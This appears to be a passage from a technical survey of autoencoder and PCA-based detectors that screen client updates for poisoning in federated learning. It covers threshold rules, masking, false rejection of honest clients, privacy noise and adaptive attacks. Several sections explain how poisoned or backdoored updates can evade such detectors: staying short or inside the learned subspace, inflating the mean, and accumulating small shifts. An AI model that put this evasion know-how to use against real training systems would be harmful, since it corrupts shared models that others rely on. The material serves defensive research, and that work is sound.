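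If the server excludes every client whose reconstruction error is above the mean, it excludes at least one client even when all are honest, unless all the errors are equal. If honest errors are spread symmetrically around their mean, it excludes half of the clients. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many small errors and a long tail of large ones, it excludes 37%. *FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025), an earlier version of the FL-CLEANER paper, reports that the mean rule flags almost half of the honest clients when there is no attacker.

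An attack makes the rule more accurate, because malicious errors raise the mean. Suppose again that malicious errors are 5, and that honest errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1% malicious clients, the threshold is 1.04 and the server excludes 42% of the honest clients. With 5%, the threshold is 1.2 and the server excludes 16%. With 20%, the threshold is 1.8 and the server excludes almost none. Li and colleagues measured their high F1 scores with 20% to 50% malicious clients, the range where the mean rule works best.

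They also trained with honest clients only and report "negligible performance loss" compared with plain averaging. They don't say how many clients the server removed, but by the argument above it must have removed some in every round. Removing honest updates can have little effect on performance when the server has many of them. If it drops 50 out of 100 at random, the random error of the average grows by only about 41%, and a client dropped in one round can contribute in the next.

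The data also made exclusions fairly harmless. In the MNIST split, about 20 of the 100 clients held any given digit, so even a server that removed half of them would usually keep several clients with each digit. Losing a rare class would also barely lower overall accuracy, since a model that never recognises a class with 1% of the test images loses at most one percentage point. The result shows that the mean rule can do little harm to accuracy when clients' data overlap this much, but it is little evidence about clients whose data nobody else has.

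### Masking

One very large error can hide a smaller one, an effect called masking. Suppose eight honest clients have errors of 1.2 and two attackers have errors of 3 and 40. The mean, which serves as the threshold, is 5.26, so the server removes the attacker at 40 but keeps the one at 3, even though its error is two and a half times the honest value. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't learn the threshold in advance because the server calculates it after all the updates arrive, but attackers can raise it without knowing it by sending an update with a very large error.

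Many detectors set the threshold at $k$ standard deviations above the mean. This rejects fewer honest clients but makes masking worse, because the large error also inflates the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 11.6, so the threshold is 28.4 for $k = 2$ and 40.04 for $k = 3$. With $k = 3$, the server misses both attackers.

With $k = 2$, the server can solve the problem by removing the client it flagged and recalculating the threshold. The other nine errors have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.57, so the new threshold is about 2.5 and the server catches the attacker whose error is 3. This method works only if the first pass flags at least one client.

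### A ceiling on standard deviations

When many attackers have similar errors, the first pass may flag nobody. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients has the same high error and everyone else has the same low error, with a gap $g$ between them. The mean is $\varepsilon g$ above the low error, so the attackers are $(1-\varepsilon)g$ above the mean. The variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)g^2$. Measured in standard deviations, the attackers' distance from the mean is

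$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,g}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\;g} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

The gap between the attackers' error and the honest clients' error cancels, so a larger error doesn't make the attackers any easier to catch. Their error is 3 standard deviations above the mean when they make up 10% of the clients, 2 at 20%, about 1.5 at 30% and 1 at 50%. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean therefore can't catch such a group once it makes up 20% of the clients. In general, a threshold $k$ standard deviations above the mean catches the group only while its share of the clients, $\varepsilon$, is below $1/(1+k^2)$.

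Small rounds have the same problem with a single attacker. One attacker's error among $n$ clients is at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, so a two-standard-deviation rule can never flag anyone in a round of five clients, nor can a three-standard-deviation rule in a round of ten.

FedNIA sets its threshold two standard deviations above the mean error. Hallaji and colleagues justify the form of this rule with Cantelli's inequality, which says that at most a share $1/(1+k^2)$ of any distribution can be $k$ or more standard deviations above its mean. For $k = 2$ this is 20%, the same ceiling as before. The inequality limits correct detections as well as false alarms. In their heaviest attack, ten of the 50 clients were malicious. The published rule could have removed at most nine of them in any round, because ten of 50 errors can't all be above the threshold at once.

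They also compared thresholds at one, two and three standard deviations. One standard deviation caused many more false alarms, and three caused substantially more missed attackers, so they chose two as a compromise. The ceiling at three standard deviations is only 10%, which helps explain the missed attackers, since the attacks ranged from 2% to 20% of clients.

A threshold set at a multiple of the mean also fails when too many clients are malicious. *RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) compares clients by which parts of an image their models rely on, and scores each client by how far its similarity to the others falls short of the best client's. It assumes that these scores follow an exponential distribution and excludes clients that score above about three times the mean, which would remove about 5% of honest clients. If a share $\varepsilon$ of clients is malicious and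 all of them have the same high score, while the rest score near zero, the high score is about $1/\varepsilon$ times the mean. The rule therefore stops excluding the malicious clients when they make up about 33% of the total.

### Medians and past errors

According to *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017), a single extreme value can move the mean and the standard deviation by any amount, while the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) withstand outliers in almost 50% of the data. The interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles, withstands 25%. To use the MAD in place of the standard deviation, a server multiplies it by 1.4826, the factor that *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) gives for normally distributed data.

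Suppose the eight honest errors in the masking example are spread out a little, at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. With the attackers at 3 and 40, the mean is still 5.26, but the median is 1.25 and the MAD is 0.2. Setting the threshold three scaled MADs above the median gives 1.25 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.2 = 2.14, so the server catches both attackers and keeps every honest client.

A server can also set the threshold at a percentile of the errors from earlier clients. *GCA* (2026) describes this as a common way to control false positives in anomaly detection without labels. If the server uses the 95th percentile of errors from clean updates, it rejects 5% of honest clients as long as their new errors follow the same distribution, regardless of how many attackers take part.

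The table gives the calculated percentage of honest clients that each of the four rules rejects in the earlier example, where honest errors are normally distributed and malicious errors are 5. Every rule catches all the attackers except where noted.

| Threshold | No attackers | 1% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 42 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0, misses all attackers | 0, misses all attackers |
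| Median + 2 scaled MADs | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 95th percentile of clean errors | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The median rule looks best here, but the share of honest clients it rejects depends on how their errors are distributed. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the rule rejects 12% of honest clients when there is no attack, compared with 5% for the mean plus two standard deviations. A long tail of large errors is likely when a few clients have unusual data, and the MAD is barely affected by these errors, so the threshold can be too low for those clients. The rule also fails when most clients are malicious, whereas the mean still falls between two well-separated groups.

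The percentile rule is reliable only if the stored errors represent those of current honest clients. If honest errors grow by 30% as training continues, the old threshold rejects about 46% of honest clients instead of 5%. If more than 5% of the stored errors come from attackers, the 95th percentile can be an attacker's error. The server should also compute these errors on individual updates that were not used to train the detector, which *SpectralKrum* does not do.

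### Why unusual honest clients get high errors

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) note that when clients have different mixes of classes, defences often flag honest outliers and miss carefully made malicious updates.

An autoencoder prioritizes directions with large variance, and a rare class adds little variance. Suppose one client in 100 has such a class, which moves its update a distance of 3 from the others. This adds only about 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² = 0.09 to the variance in that direction. If other directions have a variance of 1, the network will use its short code for them and leave out the rare direction. The client's squared error then rises by about 9, the same increase as for an attacker who moved an update the same distance in another direction that the code leaves out.

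Clients with little data can also get high errors, because an update based on few examples depends more on which examples the client happens to have. The variance of an average gradient is inversely proportional to the number of examples. This variation is spread over many directions, so a short code can't capture it. Clients with little data may also take fewer training steps per round and send smaller updates, which would offset part of the effect.

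Training the detector on more varied honest updates can reduce the number of honest clients it rejects, but it then also accepts attacks that resemble those updates. Raising the threshold likewise rejects fewer honest clients but lets more attacks through.

### Measured false positive rates

Few papers report how many honest clients their detector rejects on non-IID data. The table lists results for detectors from earlier sections. The rates for Huang's method are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

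| Detector and data | Threshold | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FedCAM, retested on non-IID data | Mean error | About half |
| Huang's two-stage VAE, MNIST, mostly two digits per client | Mean plus two standard deviations of a filtered reference set | 0.1% to 3.4% |
| FL-CLEANER, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | First large gap between sorted errors | Under 1% |
| LayerCAM-AE, SVHN and CIFAR-100 | Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, in two of three rounds | 0% |
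| FedREDefense, three image datasets | Fixed error of 0.6 | 0% |

The low rates show that false positives are not inevitable with non-IID data. But most of these experiments used attacks that change the whole model, which leaves a wide gap for the threshold. The result for LayerCAM-AE also comes from rounds with attackers, whose large errors raise the threshold and so protect honest clients from rejection. A test without attackers would be harder for any rule based on the current round's mean.

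A rejection rate averaged over all honest clients can also hide how often minority clients are rejected. *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data* (Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer, 2023) counts rejections of minority clients separately. Its baseline measures each update's distance from the average update and rejects updates whose distance is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third. The baseline uses no autoencoder, but the threshold problem is the same. If the distances were normally distributed, this rule would reject about 0.7% of clients.

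In a test with US income data, 30 clients held records of people who were not Black, 19 held records of Black people, and one flipped labels. Over 100 rounds, the baseline rejected 183 of the 1,900 honest minority updates, or 9.6%. The rejection rates were 13.3% for South Asian athletes in a dataset of Olympic competitors and 14.3% for divorced customers in a bank's marketing data. Clients with minority records made up about a third or more of all clients in these tests, so updates from a rarer group might be rejected more often.

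The best of the three alternatives lowered the rates to between 5.4% and 8.3%. In it, minority clients publish attributes such as gender or ethnicity, and the server groups similar clients and looks for outliers within each group. This gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. The method also needs fairly large groups, because the quartile rule can never reject anyone, including an attacker, in a group of exactly three. However, the model was most accurate with a minimum group size of three.

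### What a wrong rejection costs

If a server rejects the clients that have examples of a rare class in 14% of rounds, the class loses about 14% of its influence on the model. The model never learns the class if the server rejects these clients in every round and no other client has examples of it.

The number of honest clients rejected depends on how the server responds to a flag, as well as on the threshold. Suppose a rule wrongly flags each honest client in 2.3% of rounds, independently. Tolpegin and colleagues proposed banning flagged clients from future rounds, but a ban after a single flag would exclude about 90% of honest clients that take part in 100 rounds. If the server instead requires flags in two of three rounds, as LayerCAM-AE does, the chance of a wrong exclusion in any three rounds is about 0.16%. Requiring repeated flags protects honest clients whose errors are high by chance,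 but not those whose data are always unusual.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on honest clients with skewed data, which they call poor clients. They compared *RAB²-DEF* with an older defence, DDaBA, that ranks clients by their models' accuracy on the server's data. Under a label-flipping attack, DDaBA discarded about one of the five poor clients per round on average, and in some rounds all five. *RAB²-DEF* discarded between 0.12 and 0.23 per round, and both defences caught nearly all the attackers. A discarded client kept the model it had trained locally. At the end of training, the poor clients' average accuracy on handwritten characters was 84.3% with DDaBA and 97.9% with *RAB²-DEF*. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 75.9% and 88.0%.

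Exclusion may not explain the whole difference. When attackers sent random weights, DDaBA discarded only about 0.25 poor clients per round on the handwriting data, but poor clients' accuracy was still 13 points lower than with *RAB²-DEF*. So few exclusions could fully explain that gap only if they came at the end of training.

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists harms to clients beyond lost accuracy: damage to reputation, exclusion from future tasks, missed payments and fewer chances to collaborate. A hospital wrongly labelled as an attacker might leave the federation and take its unusual data with it.

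### Noise added for privacy

Clients sometimes add noise to their updates to provide differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single person's data from a result. A number called the privacy budget sets how strict the limit is, and a smaller budget requires more noise. Like an attacker's additive noise, this noise raises the reconstruction error, but it does so for every client.

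Noise makes attacks harder to detect because it raises the reconstruction error by a different amount for each client. If the increase were constant, the server could raise the threshold by the same amount. Suppose each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 3,000 numbers in its surrogate vector, and the autoencoder reconstructs none of it. The squared error rises by about 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 across clients. An attack that adds 5 to the squared error is still detectable, but one that adds 0.5 is not. If the noise is ten times as large, the standard deviation of the increase is about 77, which hides both attacks. A trusted server can avoid this by running the detector first and adding the noise after averaging.

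*Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Alonso and Alishahi, 2024) tested an autoencoder under different privacy budgets. They scored MNIST images rather than client updates, so the results apply to updates only indirectly. They added 500 to 5,000 subtly altered images to the test set and used one rule for small budgets and another for large ones.

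For budgets up to 1, the noise made the loss of individual images too erratic to use, so Alonso and Alishahi measured accuracy over batches of 200 images and discarded the whole batch if accuracy fell by 0.2. For budgets from 5 to 30, they discarded each image whose loss was more than 0.03 above the loss on unaltered data.

| Privacy budget | Poisoned images caught | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|
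| 0.1 to 1 | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| 5 to 30 | 95.7% | 41.0% |

With small budgets, the detector did worse than chance. Discarding 83.6% of all images at random would catch about 83.6% of the poisoned ones. With 1,500 poisoned images, the detector caught 10.6% of them and discarded 84% of the clean ones. With 3,000, it caught all of them only because it discarded every image.

The detector rejected 46% of clean images at a privacy budget of 5 and about 32% at a budget of 30, but privacy noise is not the only cause of these false positives. The threshold probably explains much of the remaining 32%. The loss on unaltered data was about 2.30 at a budget of 5, so adding 0.03 puts the threshold barely above the average for clean images. Like the mean rule, this threshold rejects many clean images simply because they are somewhat harder to reconstruct than average.

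## Can a poisoned update look normal to the detector?

A threshold only helps if malicious updates have higher reconstruction errors than honest ones. A malicious update with a low error passes any reasonable threshold, and an attacker can produce one without knowing anything about the detector.

### Short vectors get low errors

A poisoned update close to the average update has a small PCA residual because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the residual can't exceed the update's length after centring. Suppose honest updates have a length of 10 after centring and the subspace captures 60% of their squared length, which leaves a squared residual of 40. A poisoned update of length 1 after centring has a squared residual of at most 1, even if it points in a direction no honest update has taken. A non-linear autoencoder has no such strict limit, but it usually reconstructs inputs near the average as something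 near the average, so their errors are low too.

In *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) studied free riders, clients that fake their updates without training to collect a reward or obtain the final model. In their test, 99 clients trained a digit classifier with almost 200,000 parameters on IID MNIST data, while one free rider sent random numbers between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The server trained an autoencoder on the clients' updates, and the free rider's update looked the most normal, with the lowest reconstruction error of all 100.

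Lin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder could easily memorise the fake update because its values varied so little. The update's small size may be enough to explain its low error. After about round 10, honest updates had roughly the same standard deviation as random numbers from a range ten times as wide as the free rider's, so their squared length was about 100 times as large. Even if the autoencoder returned only zeros for the free rider, it would have to reconstruct about 99% of an honest update's squared length to give the honest client an equally low error.

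Free riders don't intend to damage the model, but they can do so by lowering the detector's threshold. Suppose honest clients' reconstruction errors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and 20% of the clients are free riders with errors of 0.1. The round's mean error is then 0.82. A server that uses this mean as its threshold rejects about 82% of the honest clients and keeps every free rider.

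### Adding a density model

Lin and colleagues did catch the free rider with DAGMM, a detector introduced in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. It trains an autoencoder together with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a combination of several normal distributions. For each update, the mixture model receives a short vector $z$ that contains the code, the Euclidean distance between the update and its reconstruction, and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. The anomaly score, called the energy, is

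$$E(z) = -\log \sum_k \phi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th normal distribution, $\mu_k$ its mean and $\Sigma_k$ its covariance. The energy is high in regions with few updates.

The cosine distance helps because it ignores length. If the reconstruction of a random vector points in an unrelated direction, the angle is about 90° however short the vector is. Lin and colleagues think the cosine distance contributed to the result, along with the autoencoder's code. A density model can also flag an error for being unusually low, which an upper threshold on the error can't do. DAGMM still found a free rider whose random numbers had the same spread as honest updates, including when most clients held only one digit.

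Early in training, DAGMM failed to detect a free rider that sent back the shared model's most recent change. When the server applied only about 30% of the average update in each round, this copy was much shorter than an honest update but pointed in a similar direction, so the angle did not reveal it. Lin and colleagues then added the standard deviation of the update's values to $z$, and this version detected the free rider. With 20 free riders that also added noise, no threshold separated all of them from the honest clients, although including the standard deviation still improved the ranking. All of these tests used MNIST and a two-layer network.

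A simpler remedy is to divide the squared error by the update's squared length, as *FedREDefense* does. A short random vector then scores close to 1, just as a long one does. But honest updates also shrink as the model converges, and if what remains is mostly random variation, their relative errors rise too.

### Zero error far from the data

As the earlier example of (30, 30) showed, an update can also be very long and still have no reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that for PCA and linear autoencoders such points exist at any distance from the training data. Let the columns of $U$ be the principal components, and take any point in the subspace, $a = Uc$, where $c$ is a list of coordinates. The components have length one and are at right angles to each other, so $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix and the reconstruction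 is

$$UU^\top a = U(U^\top U)c = Uc = a$$

The error is zero for every choice of $c$. To see how far $a$ can be from the training data, let $p_i$ be the projection of training update $x_i$ onto the subspace. The difference $x_i - p_i$ is at right angles to the subspace, and $p_i - a$ lies inside it, so

$$\lVert x_i - a\rVert^2 = \lVert x_i - p_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_i - a\rVert^2$$

The training set is finite, so moving $a$ outwards within the subspace can make the last term as large as desired for every $x_i$ at once. A fully trained linear autoencoder reconstructs updates the same way as PCA, so the proof applies to both.

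The linear case has another weakness, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same residual. If honest updates averaged zero, an attacker could reverse the signs of an update without changing its error. In practice, the average isn't zero and the server subtracts it, which shifts a reversed update by twice the average. The detector can catch the attack only from the part of this shift that lies outside the subspace.

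Non-linear autoencoders can fail in a similar way. Beyond the edge of the training data, moving farther out may not switch any further ReLU units on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders to compress two-dimensional points to a single number. With ReLU units, some regions well outside the data had lower reconstruction error than many of the training points. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided this problem, but they are harder to train in deep networks.

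An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct images unlike those it was trained on. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched the codes for images that the network could reconstruct well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

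The size of this gap is partly a result of the method. The decoder produced the image from two numbers, so encoding it again could lose little detail, whereas two numbers can't describe all the variation in real handwriting. The experiment shows that the region exists, but not how often an ordinary anomaly would fall into it. Even if such anomalies are rare, the weakness matters because an attacker can deliberately choose an update that exploits it.

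The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. In some runs, the low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. Good results on known attacks therefore don't guarantee that a given trained detector is safe. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search their own detector for such regions before relying on it. This search is easy when the code has two numbers but requires an optimisation method when it has more.

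A server can rule out the most extreme cases by also limiting the length of updates, since an update far out in the subspace has to be long. Huang's limit on the size of the code numbers has a similar effect. Neither limit helps when the unusual update lies among the honest ones instead of beyond them.

### Gaps between groups of honest clients

Bouman and Heskes trained the same kind of network on images of the digits 0 and 1, and found an image mixing the two that had a reconstruction error of 0.022. The training images all had errors of at least 1.61. The autoencoder had learned to rebuild both digits and could also rebuild something between them.

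With a linear network, some poisoned updates will unavoidably look normal. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map that preserves several groups of normal data must also preserve everything in their joint span. Suppose one group of clients changes only a model's first parameter and another group changes only the second. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds (1, 0) and (0, 1) perfectly also rebuilds (5, −5) perfectly, although no honest client would send it. A non-linear autoencoder could in principle rebuild only the two lines on which honest updates lie, but the usual training loss does not penalise it for rebuilding other points as well.

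This matters for non-IID data, because each new group of honest clients can enlarge the set of combinations that the detector rebuilds.

One remedy is to train the autoencoder differently. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) argues that the error should rise as the density of the training data falls, which minimising the error on normal data doesn't ensure. Yamaç and colleagues add disturbances to normal examples and train the network to return the clean version. A second loss term penalises outputs that are too close to the disturbed input, and the required distance grows with the size of the disturbance. This improved detection on standard benchmarks and on damaged images. However, the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the disturbances reach, and they tested the method on images and heart recordings, which have far fewer dimensions than most model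 updates.

### Must a harmful update stand out?

Li and colleagues argue that low errors for some malicious updates are not a serious problem, because an update close to the honest ones can do little harm. They support this with a theorem about linear regression, where the model predicts $\langle w, x\rangle$ and the loss is half the squared prediction error. Malicious clients add a disturbance $\psi$ to their normal updates and have a share $f_a$ of the averaging weight. Li and colleagues give the expected effect on a client's model after its next local training step as

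$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w_k^{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[w_k^{t+1}] = f_a\Big(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta \sum_i \langle \psi, x_{k,i}\rangle\, x_{k,i}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\hat w_k$ is client $k$'s model with the attack, $w_k$ is its model without the attack, $x_{k,i}$ are the client's examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The paper omits the proof, but the formula follows from two steps. Averaging shifts the shared model by $f_a\psi$. This shift changes the prediction for each example by $f_a\langle\psi, x_{k,i}\rangle$, and the local gradient step moves the model back by the amount in the second term.

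With a single weight, $f_a = 0.2$, $\psi = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.1$ and one example $x = 1$, the result is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.09. Halving the disturbance halves the effect. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker must choose between doing little damage and sending a drastically different update, which the detector should catch. They also think known evasion strategies don't apply, because the server sets its threshold only after all the updates arrive.

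The argument works well for crude untargeted attacks, which have to move the model a long way. It is much weaker for targeted attacks, because the theorem covers only how far the parameters move in one round, not how that movement affects the model.

### Direction and accumulation

The formula shows that size is a poor measure of harm. Independent noise with a mean of zero can be very large without shifting the expected model. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sign flipping damaged the model more than added noise did for the same share of averaging weight.

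A small shift in the wrong direction can also seriously distort predictions for a few inputs. Suppose 99% of the inputs in a linear regression are (1, 0) and 1% are (0, 1). Moving the second weight by 0.5 changes the prediction for the rare inputs by 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. If the model was accurate before, the average squared error rises by only 0.0025. An attacker who cares only about the rare inputs has succeeded, and the detector must identify the attack from a displacement of only 0.5.

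In practice, label flipping in a large network can produce a poisoned update that looks normal. In the ResNet18 comparison by Jebreel and colleagues, it changed the whole update by only about 0.7% of its length. This fits the poor results Tripathi and colleagues got with *SpectralKrum* against the same attack.

Small effects can also add up over many rounds. Suppose an attacker moves the model by $s$ in each round along some direction, and honest training then undoes a share $c$ of the total shift. If $e_t$ is the shift after $t$ rounds, then

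$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + s$$

The total shift settles at $s/c$. If honest training undoes half the shift each round, the total never exceeds $2s$. If it undoes only 1%, the total reaches about $30s$ after 36 rounds and eventually approaches $100s$.

In the theorem by Li and colleagues, the second term provides the correction, and it is zero if $\psi$ is at right angles to every honest example. The shift then accumulates without limit. A backdoor can come close to this case because honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their updates do little to correct the model's response to it. Honest clients do have correctly labelled examples of the source class, so their updates can correct label flipping, and Tolpegin and colleagues found that its damage fades once the attackers leave.

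Measurements of real attacks fit this account. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that backdoors took an average of 36 rounds of poisoning to reach a 90% success rate, and most persisted for more than 200 rounds. A detector that checks one round at a time has to catch changes that are only a small part of the final effect.

### What a secret threshold hides

An attacker doesn't need to know the exact threshold. Honest updates have to pass too, so an update with a lower reconstruction error than most of them will pass wherever the server sets the threshold. Setting the threshold late only hinders an attacker who wants to get as close to it as possible.

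An attacker can learn what the detector treats as normal. If the server trained its autoencoder on public data, the attacker can get the same data. If the server fitted PCA to past aggregates, any client that took part in those rounds can compare the versions of the shared model it received to see how the model changed. Malicious clients can also train honestly on their own data to see what normal updates look like.

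A surrogate vector gives the server a better secret, because the attacker doesn't know which weights the vector samples. This helps against an attack that looks normal in some parts of the update and unusual in others, but not if the whole update looks normal, because then every sample does too.

Attackers can also automate the imitation by training their own autoencoder on honest updates and using it to generate malicious ones that resemble them, as *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) reports that malicious clients systematically evade existing defences when they coordinate and adjust during training. Its proposed defence uses each client's earlier updates to estimate what it should send next, and restored accuracy to more than 90% within a few rounds. Attackers then have to imitate each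 client's past behaviour as well, but a detector that adjusts to past updates can also adjust to slow poisoning.

### Room for small deviations

Fenaux and colleagues generalise these objections. They define a backdoor's deviation, $\delta$, as the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones. Detectors and robust aggregation rules work best when $\delta$ is large. But any such defence that lets the model learn must accept some updates, so it will also accept a backdoor whose deviation is small enough.

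Fenaux and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round. A real attacker would normally know much less, but a defence that survives this attacker should also survive weaker ones. They used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and broke all seven defences they tested. One malicious client was enough to break Krum, and the backdoor then worked on 97.3% of triggered images. Breaking *Multi-Metrics*, which combines three measures of the distance between updates, took four malicious clients, and the backdoor then worked on 98.9%.

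None of the seven uses PCA or reconstruction error. Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack against *BART-FL*, which uses PCA, but did not run it because they expected it to work on the same principle as their attacks on Krum and *Multi-Metrics*. This is plausible, since *BART-FL* also chooses updates by their similarity to each other, but the experiments don't show how many clients the attack would need or how well the backdoor would work.

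Fenaux and colleagues assume that every detector removes a backdoor once its deviation is large enough. This assumption fails for detectors that use reconstruction error, and the failure favours the attacker. Bouman and Heskes prove that reconstruction error is zero for any deviation that stays inside the subspace, however large. A server that uses reconstruction error would need a second check, such as a limit on length, before this part of the theory applied to it.

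### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fenaux and colleagues propose combining detection with a way to remove the backdoors it misses. The server fine-tunes the shared model on a small set of clean examples, starting with a high learning rate and limiting the size of each gradient to keep training stable. This moves the model towards one trained only on clean data. It can remove a weak backdoor, but removing a strong one would take so much retraining that the model would lose accuracy on ordinary images.

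The detector and fine-tuning can each stop attacks that the other misses. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single attacker, who could send larger updates, and the backdoor worked on 87.5% of triggered images. A detector is more likely to flag large updates, so the attacker has to send small ones that fine-tuning can undo.

The table shows the results, as percentages, on CIFAR-10 with eight malicious clients out of 20. The server used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data, slightly less than the average client held. FLAME groups updates by angle, limits their length and adds noise.

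| Detection method | Backdoor success, detection only | Backdoor success, with fine-tuning | Accuracy, detection only | Accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3 | 13.7 | 80.1 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 100.0 | 26.9 | 79.9 | 76.0 |
| *Multi-Metrics* | 99.3 | 35.5 | 78.6 | 79.6 |

These are large improvements against a very strong attacker. The results were similar on MNIST and with non-IID data (α = 0.5), where the backdoor worked on 12.6% to 37.9% of triggered images. But the choice of first defence matters. When Fenaux and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a rule that takes medians of group averages, two malicious clients still achieved a success rate of 84.7%.

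They call the three combinations in the table "undefeated", but they count a defence as broken only if the backdoor works more than half the time. A backdoor that works on a third of triggered images could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Ordinary accuracy was also 5 to 10 points below the 84.6% that an undefended model reached under attack.

The attacker may also not have been the strongest possible one. Fenaux and colleagues reuse their attacks on the detectors, and argue that an attack optimal against a detector is also optimal against the combination. This would follow if $\delta$ alone determined how hard a backdoor is to remove. If direction also matters, two backdoors with the same deviation may differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, and an attacker could choose the more durable one.

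The clean data used for fine-tuning must come from the same distribution as the clients' data. The VAE detector of Li and colleagues has a similar requirement, so a server with such data could use them for both fine-tuning and detection. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled examples should also help against label flipping, perhaps more directly than against a hidden trigger, but the experiments tested only backdoors.

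### Measuring several things at once

*FLTracer* provides the best evidence that a detector can tightly limit adaptive attackers. It doesn't use reconstruction error, but examines the signs of an update's values, how each parameter ranks among the clients' values, the output layer, and the layers that extract features. For the first three, it uses PCA to reduce each client's values to a single coordinate and flags clients more than 2.5 scaled MADs from the median. For the feature layers, it compares clients with each other and with their own earlier behaviour, using a Kalman filter, which predicts a changing system's next state from past observations.

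Separating the features prevents thousands of normal values elsewhere in the update from hiding an anomaly in one part. In 24 backdoor tests, *FLTracer* found an average of 99.1% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones, compared with 85.9% and 18.3% for DnC. When each client held only one CIFAR-10 class, *FLTracer* found 94.0% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest ones.

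Zhang and colleagues then tested attackers who knew how the detector worked, again with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows how effective each attack remained when it had to avoid particular checks.

| What the attackers tried to evade | Success rate of the backdoor | Loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on signs, ranks and output layer (untargeted attack) | – | 0.09 |
| All checks on the feature layers | 9.5% | 1.3 |
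| Comparison with other clients only | 27.1% | 0.5 |
| Comparison with the client's own past only | 14.0% | 2.4 |
| Several checks at once | 10.3% | 2.2 |

The attacks lost most of their effect because each check limited which parameters the attackers could change and by how much. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that evading detection makes an attack less effective, but in *FLTracer* that loss comes from several separate measurements. Reconstruction error reduces the whole update to one number, which many very different updates can share.

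The tests are less demanding than those by Fenaux and colleagues. *FLTracer* chose the evasion strategies used against its own detector, and some were quite rigid, such as leaving whole layers unchanged. An attacker who searched for the best compromise between evasion and damage might do better. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences, but not on *FLTracer*. The 27.1% success rate was also measured after 100 rounds of training, and the effect of a longer attack could accumulate further.
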